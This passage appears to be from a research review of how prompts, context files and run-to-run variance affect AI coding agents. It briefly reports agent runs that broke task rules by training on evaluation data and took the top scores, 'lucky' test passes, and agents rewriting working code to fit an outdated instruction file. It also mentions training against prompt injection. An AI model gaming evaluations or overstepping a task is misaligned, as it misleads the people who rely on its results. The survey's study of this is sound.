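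Nearly all the runs improved the program, but by very different amounts. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. When two pairings on the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Upgrading from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, but the larger model would have scored lower in 28% of comparisons using one run of each.

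They estimate the number of runs needed for each version as 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)<sup>2</sup>. The formula applies to prompt changes as well as model changes. If rewriting an instruction improves the result by half a standard deviation, confirming it takes about 64 runs with the old wording and 64 with the new. If a developer edits the prompt, runs the agent once and gets better code, that is very weak evidence that the edit helped.

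### Taking the best of several attempts

Variation between runs is useful if the user can tell good results from bad ones. In the R2E-Gym program at temperature 0, Devstral 2 solved 35.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 60.3% in at least one of five. To reach 60.3% in practice, a user would have to pick a successful attempt whenever there was one, which would require tests as good as the benchmark's hidden ones.

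Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested a more realistic method. They discarded attempts that broke the rules, kept the one that scored best on data the agent was allowed to use, and then scored it on the unseen flights.

| Attempts | Median score of the chosen program | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 |
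| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts gave more than half the improvement that ten did. From one attempt to ten, the 5th percentile rose three times as much as the 95th, so repetition mainly protects against an unlucky run. A few attempts are enough to get a better program, but far too few to show which agent or prompt is better on average.

The task instructions forbade training on the evaluation data and calculating statistics from the flights being scored. Only ten of the 312 runs did either, but they included the seven highest scores, so choosing the top result without checking for violations would have selected a program that broke the instructions. The gains also depended on the year. On flights from 2007, the chosen models kept only a third of their improvement over the original program.

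When software has no numerical score, tests or a reviewer must choose among the runs. An agent's decision that it has finished is a poor guide to whether it has solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. An agent can also pass the tests through a poor process. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 runs on SWE-bench Verified and classed 10.7% of the passing ones as lucky because, for example, the agent had retried blindly or never checked its work. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

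### Do context files raise the success rate?

A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, gives a coding agent standing instructions for a project. The agent program adds the file's contents to the prompt for every task. Typical files describe the code's layout, its build and test commands, and the project's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and agent makers recommend them.

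Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help coding agents. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no context files, and built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written one. Four pairings of agent and model attempted each task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. They also attempted each new task with the developers' own file; these files averaged 641 words.

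| Success on the 138 new tasks | No file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points, or 13 more successes in 552 attempts (p = 0.21). Model-written files lowered it by about two points here and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, and neither change is significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones, by 4.2 points (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues describe that margin as 7%, which is a relative figure.

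An agent that solves about half of 138 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, which is more than the 2.4-point gain. Part of that error comes from which tasks are in the benchmark and cancels out when both sides of a comparison use the same tasks, but the variation between runs remains. The typical standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points on 500 tasks, corresponds to about 2.9 points on 138 tasks, and to about 4 points for the difference between two runs of one agent. Averaging over four agents halves that to about 2 points, so running the agents twice with no file could easily produce a 2.4-point gap. The results are also compatible with a real gain of up to about 6 points, which many teams would find worthwhile.

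*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated each attempt three times, on newer models but fewer tasks. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects, and two of them went only to Codex. In one condition, every prompt included the full context file. In another, the agent could look up pages of project documentation on demand.

| Successful runs | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
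|---|---|---|
| No context file | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| Full file in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Pages to look up | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

The null result is less clear than it looks because the design could have missed a large effect. In Khatri's own simulation, the design detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were so easy that an agent always passed or so hard that it always failed, and no file could change the score on those.

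Khatri also inspected four tasks where an agent had failed only a few tests. None of the failures happened because the agent lacked a fact about the project that a context file would normally contain. In one task, the agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the agent's code renewed a login token only after a request had failed, when it was supposed to renew the token before it expired. Khatri concludes that agents fall short on skill rather than on knowledge of the project.

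The login example may also reflect a gap in the task description. The prompts were developers' descriptions of their own changes, and if this one left out when to renew the token, a skilled programmer might have made the same choice as the agent. Khatri reran this task and one other near miss on both agents. The context file never turned a consistent failure into a pass. On the login task, Claude Code passed two of three runs with no file, one with the full file and none with the look-up pages. Three runs per condition are too few to show that the extra text did harm.

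Both trials score code only by whether it passes behavioural tests. Many lines in context files concern naming, style or which library to prefer, and code can violate all of these and still pass. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the files make agents follow a team's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for unusual conventions that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

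### What the files do change

Agents generally do what context files tell them. In the trial by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. With model-written files, this extra work raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. With the developers' files, it raised the cost by about 19% on average. Removing the section on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in its success rate.

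Agents given an overview of the code's layout, which agent makers recommend, took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without one, except GPT-5.1 mini, which took more. It ran commands to find and read the context file, sometimes repeatedly, although the file's contents were already in the prompt.

Most of the information in the model-written files was probably available elsewhere in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation, these files raised the success rate by an average of 2.7 points across the three pairings they tested. The gain is too small to be sure of, but a context file is more useful in a project with little other documentation. File length had no visible effect on success or cost.

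A single useful line in a context file can change an agent's work. For example, the context file of opshin, a compiler and one of Khatri's three projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes.

| Claude Code on opshin | Full test suite runs per attempt | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 3.67 | 2,689 seconds |
| Full file in the prompt | 2.44 | 2,066 seconds |
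| Page to look up | 1.67 | 2,032 seconds |

With the warning, Claude Code ran targeted tests more often and finished about ten minutes sooner. An agent has to run a test suite to learn how slow it is. The evidence is weak, because it comes from five tasks, the p-value for the time saved is 0.125, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after looking at the data. Codex showed no such saving. On another project, whose tests run quickly, Claude Code was slightly slower with the file.

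Another trial found a broad gain in speed. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median time from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (29%) and median output tokens by 17%. Busy servers can slow an agent down but don't change how much it writes, so the drop in tokens suggests that the agent really did less work.

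Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code worked, so their results don't show whether agents did less work without producing worse code. They checked 50 outputs to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. They suspect that context files reduce how much agents need to explore the project, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured exploration directly and found that it increased. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Lulla and colleagues included only projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and a project description, and only changes of at most 100 lines, where finding the right place to edit may be a larger share of the work. Khatri's runs with Codex showed no difference, with 32 tool calls per attempt in all three conditions.

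Other trials also produced conflicting results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) lists one evaluation in which rules files raised task success and another in which they made no measurable difference to correctness. It also describes ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into automatic checks outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules under these checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. A team that needs a rule followed every time is better off checking it with software.

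### Files that no longer match the code

Context files can become outdated as the code changes. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which all the existing code followed one convention and the context file prescribed another. For instance, the code might record messages with Python's `logging` module while the file still required `print`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice.

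The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working modules to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 of those runs.

These errors were fairly stable. Codex's 20 rewrites occurred in only 12 of the 40 projects, so in eight projects it rewrote the code both times. A developer who ran the agent twice and got the same result would have had no reason to suspect the file. Underspecified prompts can also lead a model to repeat the same wrong behaviour, but here the cause is an instruction that was once correct.

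Xu and Wu attribute the result to the context file reaching the model in the user's message, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation contradicts it and to report the conflict.

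| Runs of both agents | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that follow the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs that rewrite existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Runs that pass all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since directly telling the models which source to trust might work however they usually rank the sources. The sentence also suits only projects where the file is the outdated part. If a team moving from `print` to `logging` writes the new rule in the file first, while most of the code still uses `print`, the same sentence would lead the agent to add more `print` calls.

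The experiment shows that agents don't ignore context files, and that a single wrong line can break working code. Other trials probably found no average gain in correctness because most lines in most files cover things the agent can find out for itself or things the tests don't measure.

### Vague and detailed requests to agents

The task description itself had a much larger effect. To check their method, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench Lite issues in the same standard format as their new tasks, with steps to reproduce the problem, the expected and actual behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification.

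| Success on SWE-bench Lite | Original issue | Rewritten issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no context file | 57.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2, model-written context file | 54.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, no context file | 30.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, model-written context file | 32.4% | 44.9% |

Without a context file, the gains were 14 and 17 points. The difference between two runs on 300 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points by the earlier estimate, so these gains are far too large to be run-to-run noise. Unsurprisingly, the context files did not make up for the thinner original descriptions, since a file that describes a whole project can't contain the details of one bug.

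The model that rewrote the issues had seen the correct fix. It was told not to give away the solution but to include the exact wording of any message the fix displays, which hidden tests sometimes check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of the 300 original tasks, which found that 10% lacked necessary information, including names or exact strings. Some of the gain must come from supplying facts that no agent could have guessed, and some may come from hints about the fix, as with the prompts that Zi and colleagues derived from reference solutions.

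Results on the large freelance projects in the SWE-Clar trial depended even more on how complete the request was. *RealSWE* (2026) sorts the information in requests by type. Stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate most for bug fixes, and explaining the motivation raised it most for new features. Real users seldom include either. Only 5.4% of their bug reports to agents state the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% of the benchmark's, so benchmark scores probably overstate how well agents do on everyday requests.

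Requests can also be vague in the middle of a job. In part of the WatchPoint study, two graduate students tried out web pages that an agent had failed to build correctly and wrote comments for its second attempt. One mostly wrote specific remarks, such as that a sidebar was not at the bottom of a small screen, and the agent then fixed 8 of 13 tasks. The other was often vaguer, writing comments such as "I think it's fine", and the agent fixed 4 of 9. The difference could easily be chance. On a similar set of projects, the same model fixed about 45% of its failed tasks from the test errors alone, so a vague comment may add nothing to those errors.

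Some gaps in a prompt affect every model. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, by writing extra tests for solutions that had already passed. In 29 of the tasks, the prompt left out a requirement that most of the successful models failed to meet. One task was to add a flag showing whether a scrolling log's view is following its newest entries. An extra test checked the flag while the log was still empty, and every model that had passed the benchmark's own tests failed it.

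## Observations of developers' prompts, and the guidance drawn from them

Researchers wrote or edited most of the prompts in these experiments. The prompts developers write for their own work are harder to study because most conversations with a model stay private. Some open-source developers share theirs by linking to a ChatGPT conversation from a pull request, which is a public proposal to change a project's code. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) used 265 of these pull requests to trace what happened to the code each prompt produced.

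### From ChatGPT conversations to pull requests

Sserunjogi and colleagues scored every prompt from 0 to 2 on three properties.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Neither the place to change nor evidence such as code, logs or errors | One of the two | Both |
| Specificity | A vague request | A goal, with scope or constraints incomplete | Goal, scope and constraints |
| Verification | No way to check the answer | Expected behaviour only implied | A concrete criterion, such as a test or a sample output |

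One developer asked for Kotlin code, using a named library, to draw white text with a black outline on an image. The prompt scored 1 for context and 2 for both specificity and verification, since anyone can see whether the text is white and the outline black. On average, developers were much better at describing their situation than at explaining how to check the answer, scoring 1.48 for context, 1.08 for specificity and 0.58 for verification.

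An earlier project, PatchTrack, had already compared ChatGPT's code with the final change in each pull request.

| Outcome | Pull requests | Average total score, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer used some or all of ChatGPT's code | 89 | 3.96 |
| ChatGPT wrote code, but the developer didn't use it | 53 | 3.00 |
| ChatGPT gave only an explanation | 80 | 2.11 |
| Pull request closed without merging | 43 | 3.53 |

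Sserunjogi and colleagues left out the closed pull requests and estimated how one more point on each property changed the results at three stages.

| One more point of | Odds that ChatGPT wrote code | Odds that the developer used the code | Share of the code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 2.2 times as high | 2.3 times as high | 12.5 points more |
| Specificity | 63 times as high | No significant effect | No significant effect |
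| Verification | No significant effect | 7.8 times as high | No significant effect |

Odds ratios make changes in probability look larger than they are. ChatGPT wrote code in 64% of these cases, and an odds ratio of 2.2 would raise that to 79%. When ChatGPT did write code, developers used it 63% of the time, and an odds ratio of 7.8 would raise that to 93%. After adjusting for the size of the pull request, the effect of context on whether developers used the code falls just short of statistical significance.

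The first column shows only whether the model returned any code. Sserunjogi and colleagues call this code "actionable", but nobody ran it. Many of the conversations without code were never requests for code. One developer asked what people usually call a certain kind of function in a web framework, got an explanation, and scored 0 for specificity because the prompt set no programming task. Much of the huge effect of specificity therefore reflects whether the developer asked for code at all. Verification unsurprisingly made no difference here, because a way to check the answer doesn't turn a question into a request for a program.

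The scoring inflates the effect of specificity further. Two annotators independently scored a sample of 80 prompts, and their agreement ranged from moderate to worse than chance, depending on the property and the outcome. Sserunjogi and colleagues then had ChatGPT score some combinations of property and outcome, and people score the rest. For specificity, people scored the prompts that led to code and ChatGPT scored those that didn't. On the sample, ChatGPT's specificity scores averaged 0.2 points lower than the human ones, so the prompts without code were probably scored more strictly.

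The verification scores have the same flaw at the stage where verification seems to matter most. People scored the prompts whose code the developer used, and ChatGPT scored those whose code the developer rejected. ChatGPT's verification scores averaged only 0.04 points below the human ones, so the bias is probably small.

Even with perfect scoring, such data can't show that a better prompt caused the outcome. Developers who explain how to check an answer may know the project better, have smaller tasks, or be more skilled at fixing the code they get back. Causation could also run in reverse, because the scored text included follow-up messages. A developer who already plans to use the code has a reason to reply with the expected output, which raises the verification score. Sserunjogi and colleagues controlled for pull request size and, in further checks, for prompt length, but neither measures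 a developer's skill or intention to use the code.

The outcomes of the pull requests don't fit a simple causal explanation either. None of the three properties predicted how quickly maintainers merged a pull request, and higher verification scores were associated with faster closure without merging. Sserunjogi and colleagues suggest that explicit criteria make it easier to spot code that falls short. This is possible, but if checkable prompts produced much better code, one would expect fewer rejections.

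The link between context and the share of code kept is more believable, since a model can't infer the names and conventions of a project it hasn't been given. But the two examples of it also differ in the kind of task. A developer who pasted in a whole program and asked for a tidier version kept 85% of the answer, while one who asked for a short list of named constants kept 8%. A rewritten program can replace the original, whatever else the prompt contains. The effect also became less stable in smaller samples.

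### Ten guidelines from prompts that had failed

Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, looked for the information whose absence makes a prompt fail. They took 1,678 Python tasks from three benchmarks and four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and went through four steps:

1. Each model tried each task ten times at temperature 0. In 2,369 pairings of model and task, all ten attempts failed.
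2. The model saw the test errors and had up to five rounds to fix its code. It succeeded in 986 pairings.
3. The model then saw its failed code, the errors and the working code, and rewrote the original prompt to include whatever had been missing.
4. Midolo and colleagues ran the new prompt ten times. In 690 pairings, at least one attempt passed.

They compared the old and new prompts by hand and grouped the changes into ten guidelines. The shares below are out of 627 rewritten prompts, many of which had several changes.

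| Guideline | Share of rewrites | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the algorithm, with formulas and definitions | 57% | Supported, if the author knows the algorithm |
| Specify input and output formats and special cases | 44% | Supported: a signature helped all three models in the trial by Khojah and colleagues |
| Add examples of the function's results | 24% | Supported for two of the same three models |
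| State what must be true of the result | 23% | Supported only as part of a longer template |
| Name the libraries and explain what each is for | 19% | Listing packages had no significant effect; explaining them is untested |
| Specify errors and when to raise them | 12% | Untested on its own |
| Write "must" instead of "should" | 9% | Untested |
| State what must be true of the input | 7% | Untested on its own |
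| Use one term for one thing | 3% | Standard terms brought no reliable gain, but wrong terms did harm |
| Spell out both conditions instead of "otherwise" | 1% | Untested |

In one task, the original prompt asked for a function that converts a decimal number to binary. The rewritten prompt added that the result for a negative number should begin with a minus sign. This addition is clearly task detail, because programs that handle negative numbers in different ways could all satisfy the original prompt.

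The percentages show how often models made each change, not how much it helped. Nobody removed one addition at a time to see whether the prompt still worked. Algorithmic detail may top the list partly because the model had just seen working code and could describe it. The prompts Zi and colleagues made from reference solutions had the same advantage. Midolo and colleagues excluded rewrites that contained code or facts that only the tests revealed, but it is hard to decide which rewrites those are. One rewrite they kept says that a chart's horizontal axis must read "Frequency [Hz]". A model can't infer that label, though a developer who wants it can specify it.

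Some rewrites may have worked only because any edit can flip a borderline answer. When Akli and colleagues added formatting errors to prompts, roughly 4% of failed answers on LiveCodeBench became correct. Here, rewriting turned 29% of the pairings from consistent failure to at least one success, so chance can't account for most of it. However, a prompt that worked once in ten attempts counted as much as one that worked every time, so the guidelines address correctness but not stability.

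### What developers report doing

Midolo and colleagues asked 50 practitioners from their professional network how they judged the guidelines. Of the respondents, 88% considered it useful to specify the input and output format, and many already did so. Opinion and practice differed most clearly on examples. Respondents rated them as useful, but only 48% included them in at least a quarter of their prompts, and 8% in more than three quarters. Strong wording was the least used of the ten guidelines.

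When asked what the list had missed, seven people mentioned context from the rest of the project, such as the signatures of other functions. This matches the pull-request data. It also points to a limit of the method, since most benchmark functions stand alone and don't need such context.

These answers describe habits and opinions, and nobody tested whether the respondents' prompts worked. Only three respondents had more than ten years of experience. Midolo and colleagues also cite *Prompting in Practice* (2025), in which Otten and colleagues surveyed professional programmers and found that they mostly refine their requests over several messages. Most experiments score the answer to a single prompt, so they probably overstate the harm of an incomplete opening request when someone is there to correct it. Their results probably apply better to automated pipelines.

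### Where the AI companies ask for more detail

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know their own models well and publish prompting advice for them, but they rarely publish the tests behind that advice.

All three advise developers to be specific about the result. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. This is an easy way to find missing information, although it won't reveal a gap that both fill with the same wrong assumption.

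Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes Fable as the first model whose work depends mainly on how well the user can clarify what is still unknown. The SWE-Clar and IdeaAMBIG experiments support this, since even recent models did badly when a request left out details.

Not every official example follows the principle. Anthropic's improved version of the request "Create an analytics dashboard" asks for as many relevant features as possible and a full implementation. It is longer and more ambitious but doesn't specify any of those features, so many different dashboards would still satisfy it. Elsewhere in the same guide, Anthropic gives the better advice to request specific features explicitly.

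In 2025, Google told users of its cloud assistant to include as much context and detail as possible but to stay under 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. That limit doesn't suit large tasks, since most models in ICAE-Bench did best with a requirements document several times that long.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when detail is missing and the answer could change the result. For developers who dislike the interruptions, OpenAI supplies sample instructions that tell the model to infer the user's intent and lean towards action. Those instructions suit small, reversible jobs, but on incomplete requests they may discourage the kind of questions that helped so much in SWE-Clar.

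### Where they ask for fewer instructions

Much of the recent advice is to write less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe the outcome over long ones that prescribe the process. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends one brief instruction in place of a list of behaviours, and warns that skills (files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work) written for older models are often too prescriptive. Google, quoted in Tom's Guide, advises being concise with Gemini 3.

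This is compatible with the call for detail because the two apply to different parts of the prompt. In the `second_largest` example, "Count equal numbers once" specifies what the function must do, which a model can't work out through skill alone. "Plan your approach, then write the code, then review it" describes a process that a capable model may already follow or improve on.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. In records of its own staff's sessions, the company had found contradictory instructions within a single request, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments.

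Independent experiments make this plausible. The general rules that Cheng and Mastropaolo added rarely changed scores, and context files had no clear effect on average success in the trial by Gloaguen and colleagues. These results show that general instructions often don't help, but they don't show that deleting them does. Anthropic gives no figures, so we don't know how large a loss its evaluations could have missed. It also moved some of the material from the system prompt to skills and tool descriptions, where the agent can still read it. And coding evaluations may not measure comment style and file habits, which many of the deleted rules governed.

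Anthropic now recommends keeping a project's context file short and using it mainly for the traps in the code. In Khatri's trial, one such warning, about a slow test suite, seems to have helped. OpenAI strongly recommends checking skills and AGENTS.md files for instructions that could affect the model, since GPT-6 Astra follows them more closely than its predecessors and may stop work when they conflict. The most direct support for this advice comes from Xu and Wu's experiment, in which outdated files led agents to break working code.

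### Advice that has reversed

Some newer recommendations reverse older ones from the same company. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* quotes an instruction that the model "MUST plan extensively before each function call", the kind of process rule that OpenAI now discourages. The table compares earlier and current advice with the closest evidence.

| Company | Earlier advice | Current advice | Evidence |
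|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Order the model to plan before every action | Describe the outcome and let the model choose the route | Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect on older models; untested on current ones |
| Anthropic | Set fixed rules on comments | Match the surrounding code | A similar sentence stopped agents from following outdated files |
| Anthropic | Put all guidance in the prompt | Let the agent load it when needed | No clear difference in success in Khatri's small trial |
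| Anthropic | Show examples of how to use a tool | Give the tool clear parameters | Untested |
| Anthropic | Repeat important instructions | Put them once, in the tool's description | Untested |
| Google | Lower the temperature for more predictable answers | Keep it at 1.0 for Gemini 3 | Temperature 0 lowered one agent's success rate |

The change in guidance on temperature matters most for stability. Google warns that a lower setting can make Gemini 3 repeat itself or perform worse, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting for GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on. Google's older page, *Prompt design strategies*, still describes temperature 0 as deterministic and claims that a model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt. Neither claim is reliably true on a shared server, because of the batch effect.

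Anthropic's reversal on examples applies only to explaining tools, where it found that examples confined the model to the uses shown. Its general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format and tone, and Google recommends always including some. For code, example inputs and outputs of the requested function often helped, but worked examples of other functions sharply lowered most Java scores in the trial by Cheng and Mastropaolo. Google's advice is therefore good for the first kind of example but risky for the second.

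### Roles, tags and self-checks

A few long-standing recommendations in the guides have little support from coding experiments. Anthropic advises giving the model a role and writes that even one sentence affects its behaviour and tone. That may be true of tone, but personas had no significant effect on correctness in the trial by Khojah and colleagues. Anthropic also recommends separating instructions, context and examples with XML tags. Experiments with JSON, Markdown and YAML found no significant change in pass rates, although JSON made GPT-4o's answers somewhat more alike. XML tags inside a coding prompt remain untested and might help more in prompts that mix long documents with instructions than in short benchmark tasks.

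The advice to explain the reason behind a request has better support. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 performs better when the prompt explains the purpose of the work, and in RealSWE, the motivation was the information that helped most with new features.

Anthropic also recommends ending a prompt with a request to verify the answer against test criteria, and reports that this reliably catches errors in code. No controlled experiment has tested the effect of that request on its own. The closest evidence comes from SpecFix, which got most of its improvement from running programs on the examples in the prompt. A model can do the same if the prompt contains something to check against, which developers' prompts often lack. The advice also depends on the model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says to delete such requests because the model already checks its work and asking makes it check too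 much. OpenAI similarly suggests limiting tests for small changes with GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic therefore tells developers to test any technique measured on one model before using it on another, and Google describes prompt writing as an iterative process driven by tests. This advice is hard to follow properly for coding agents, because their results vary so much that confirming a modest improvement can take dozens of runs with each version of the prompt.
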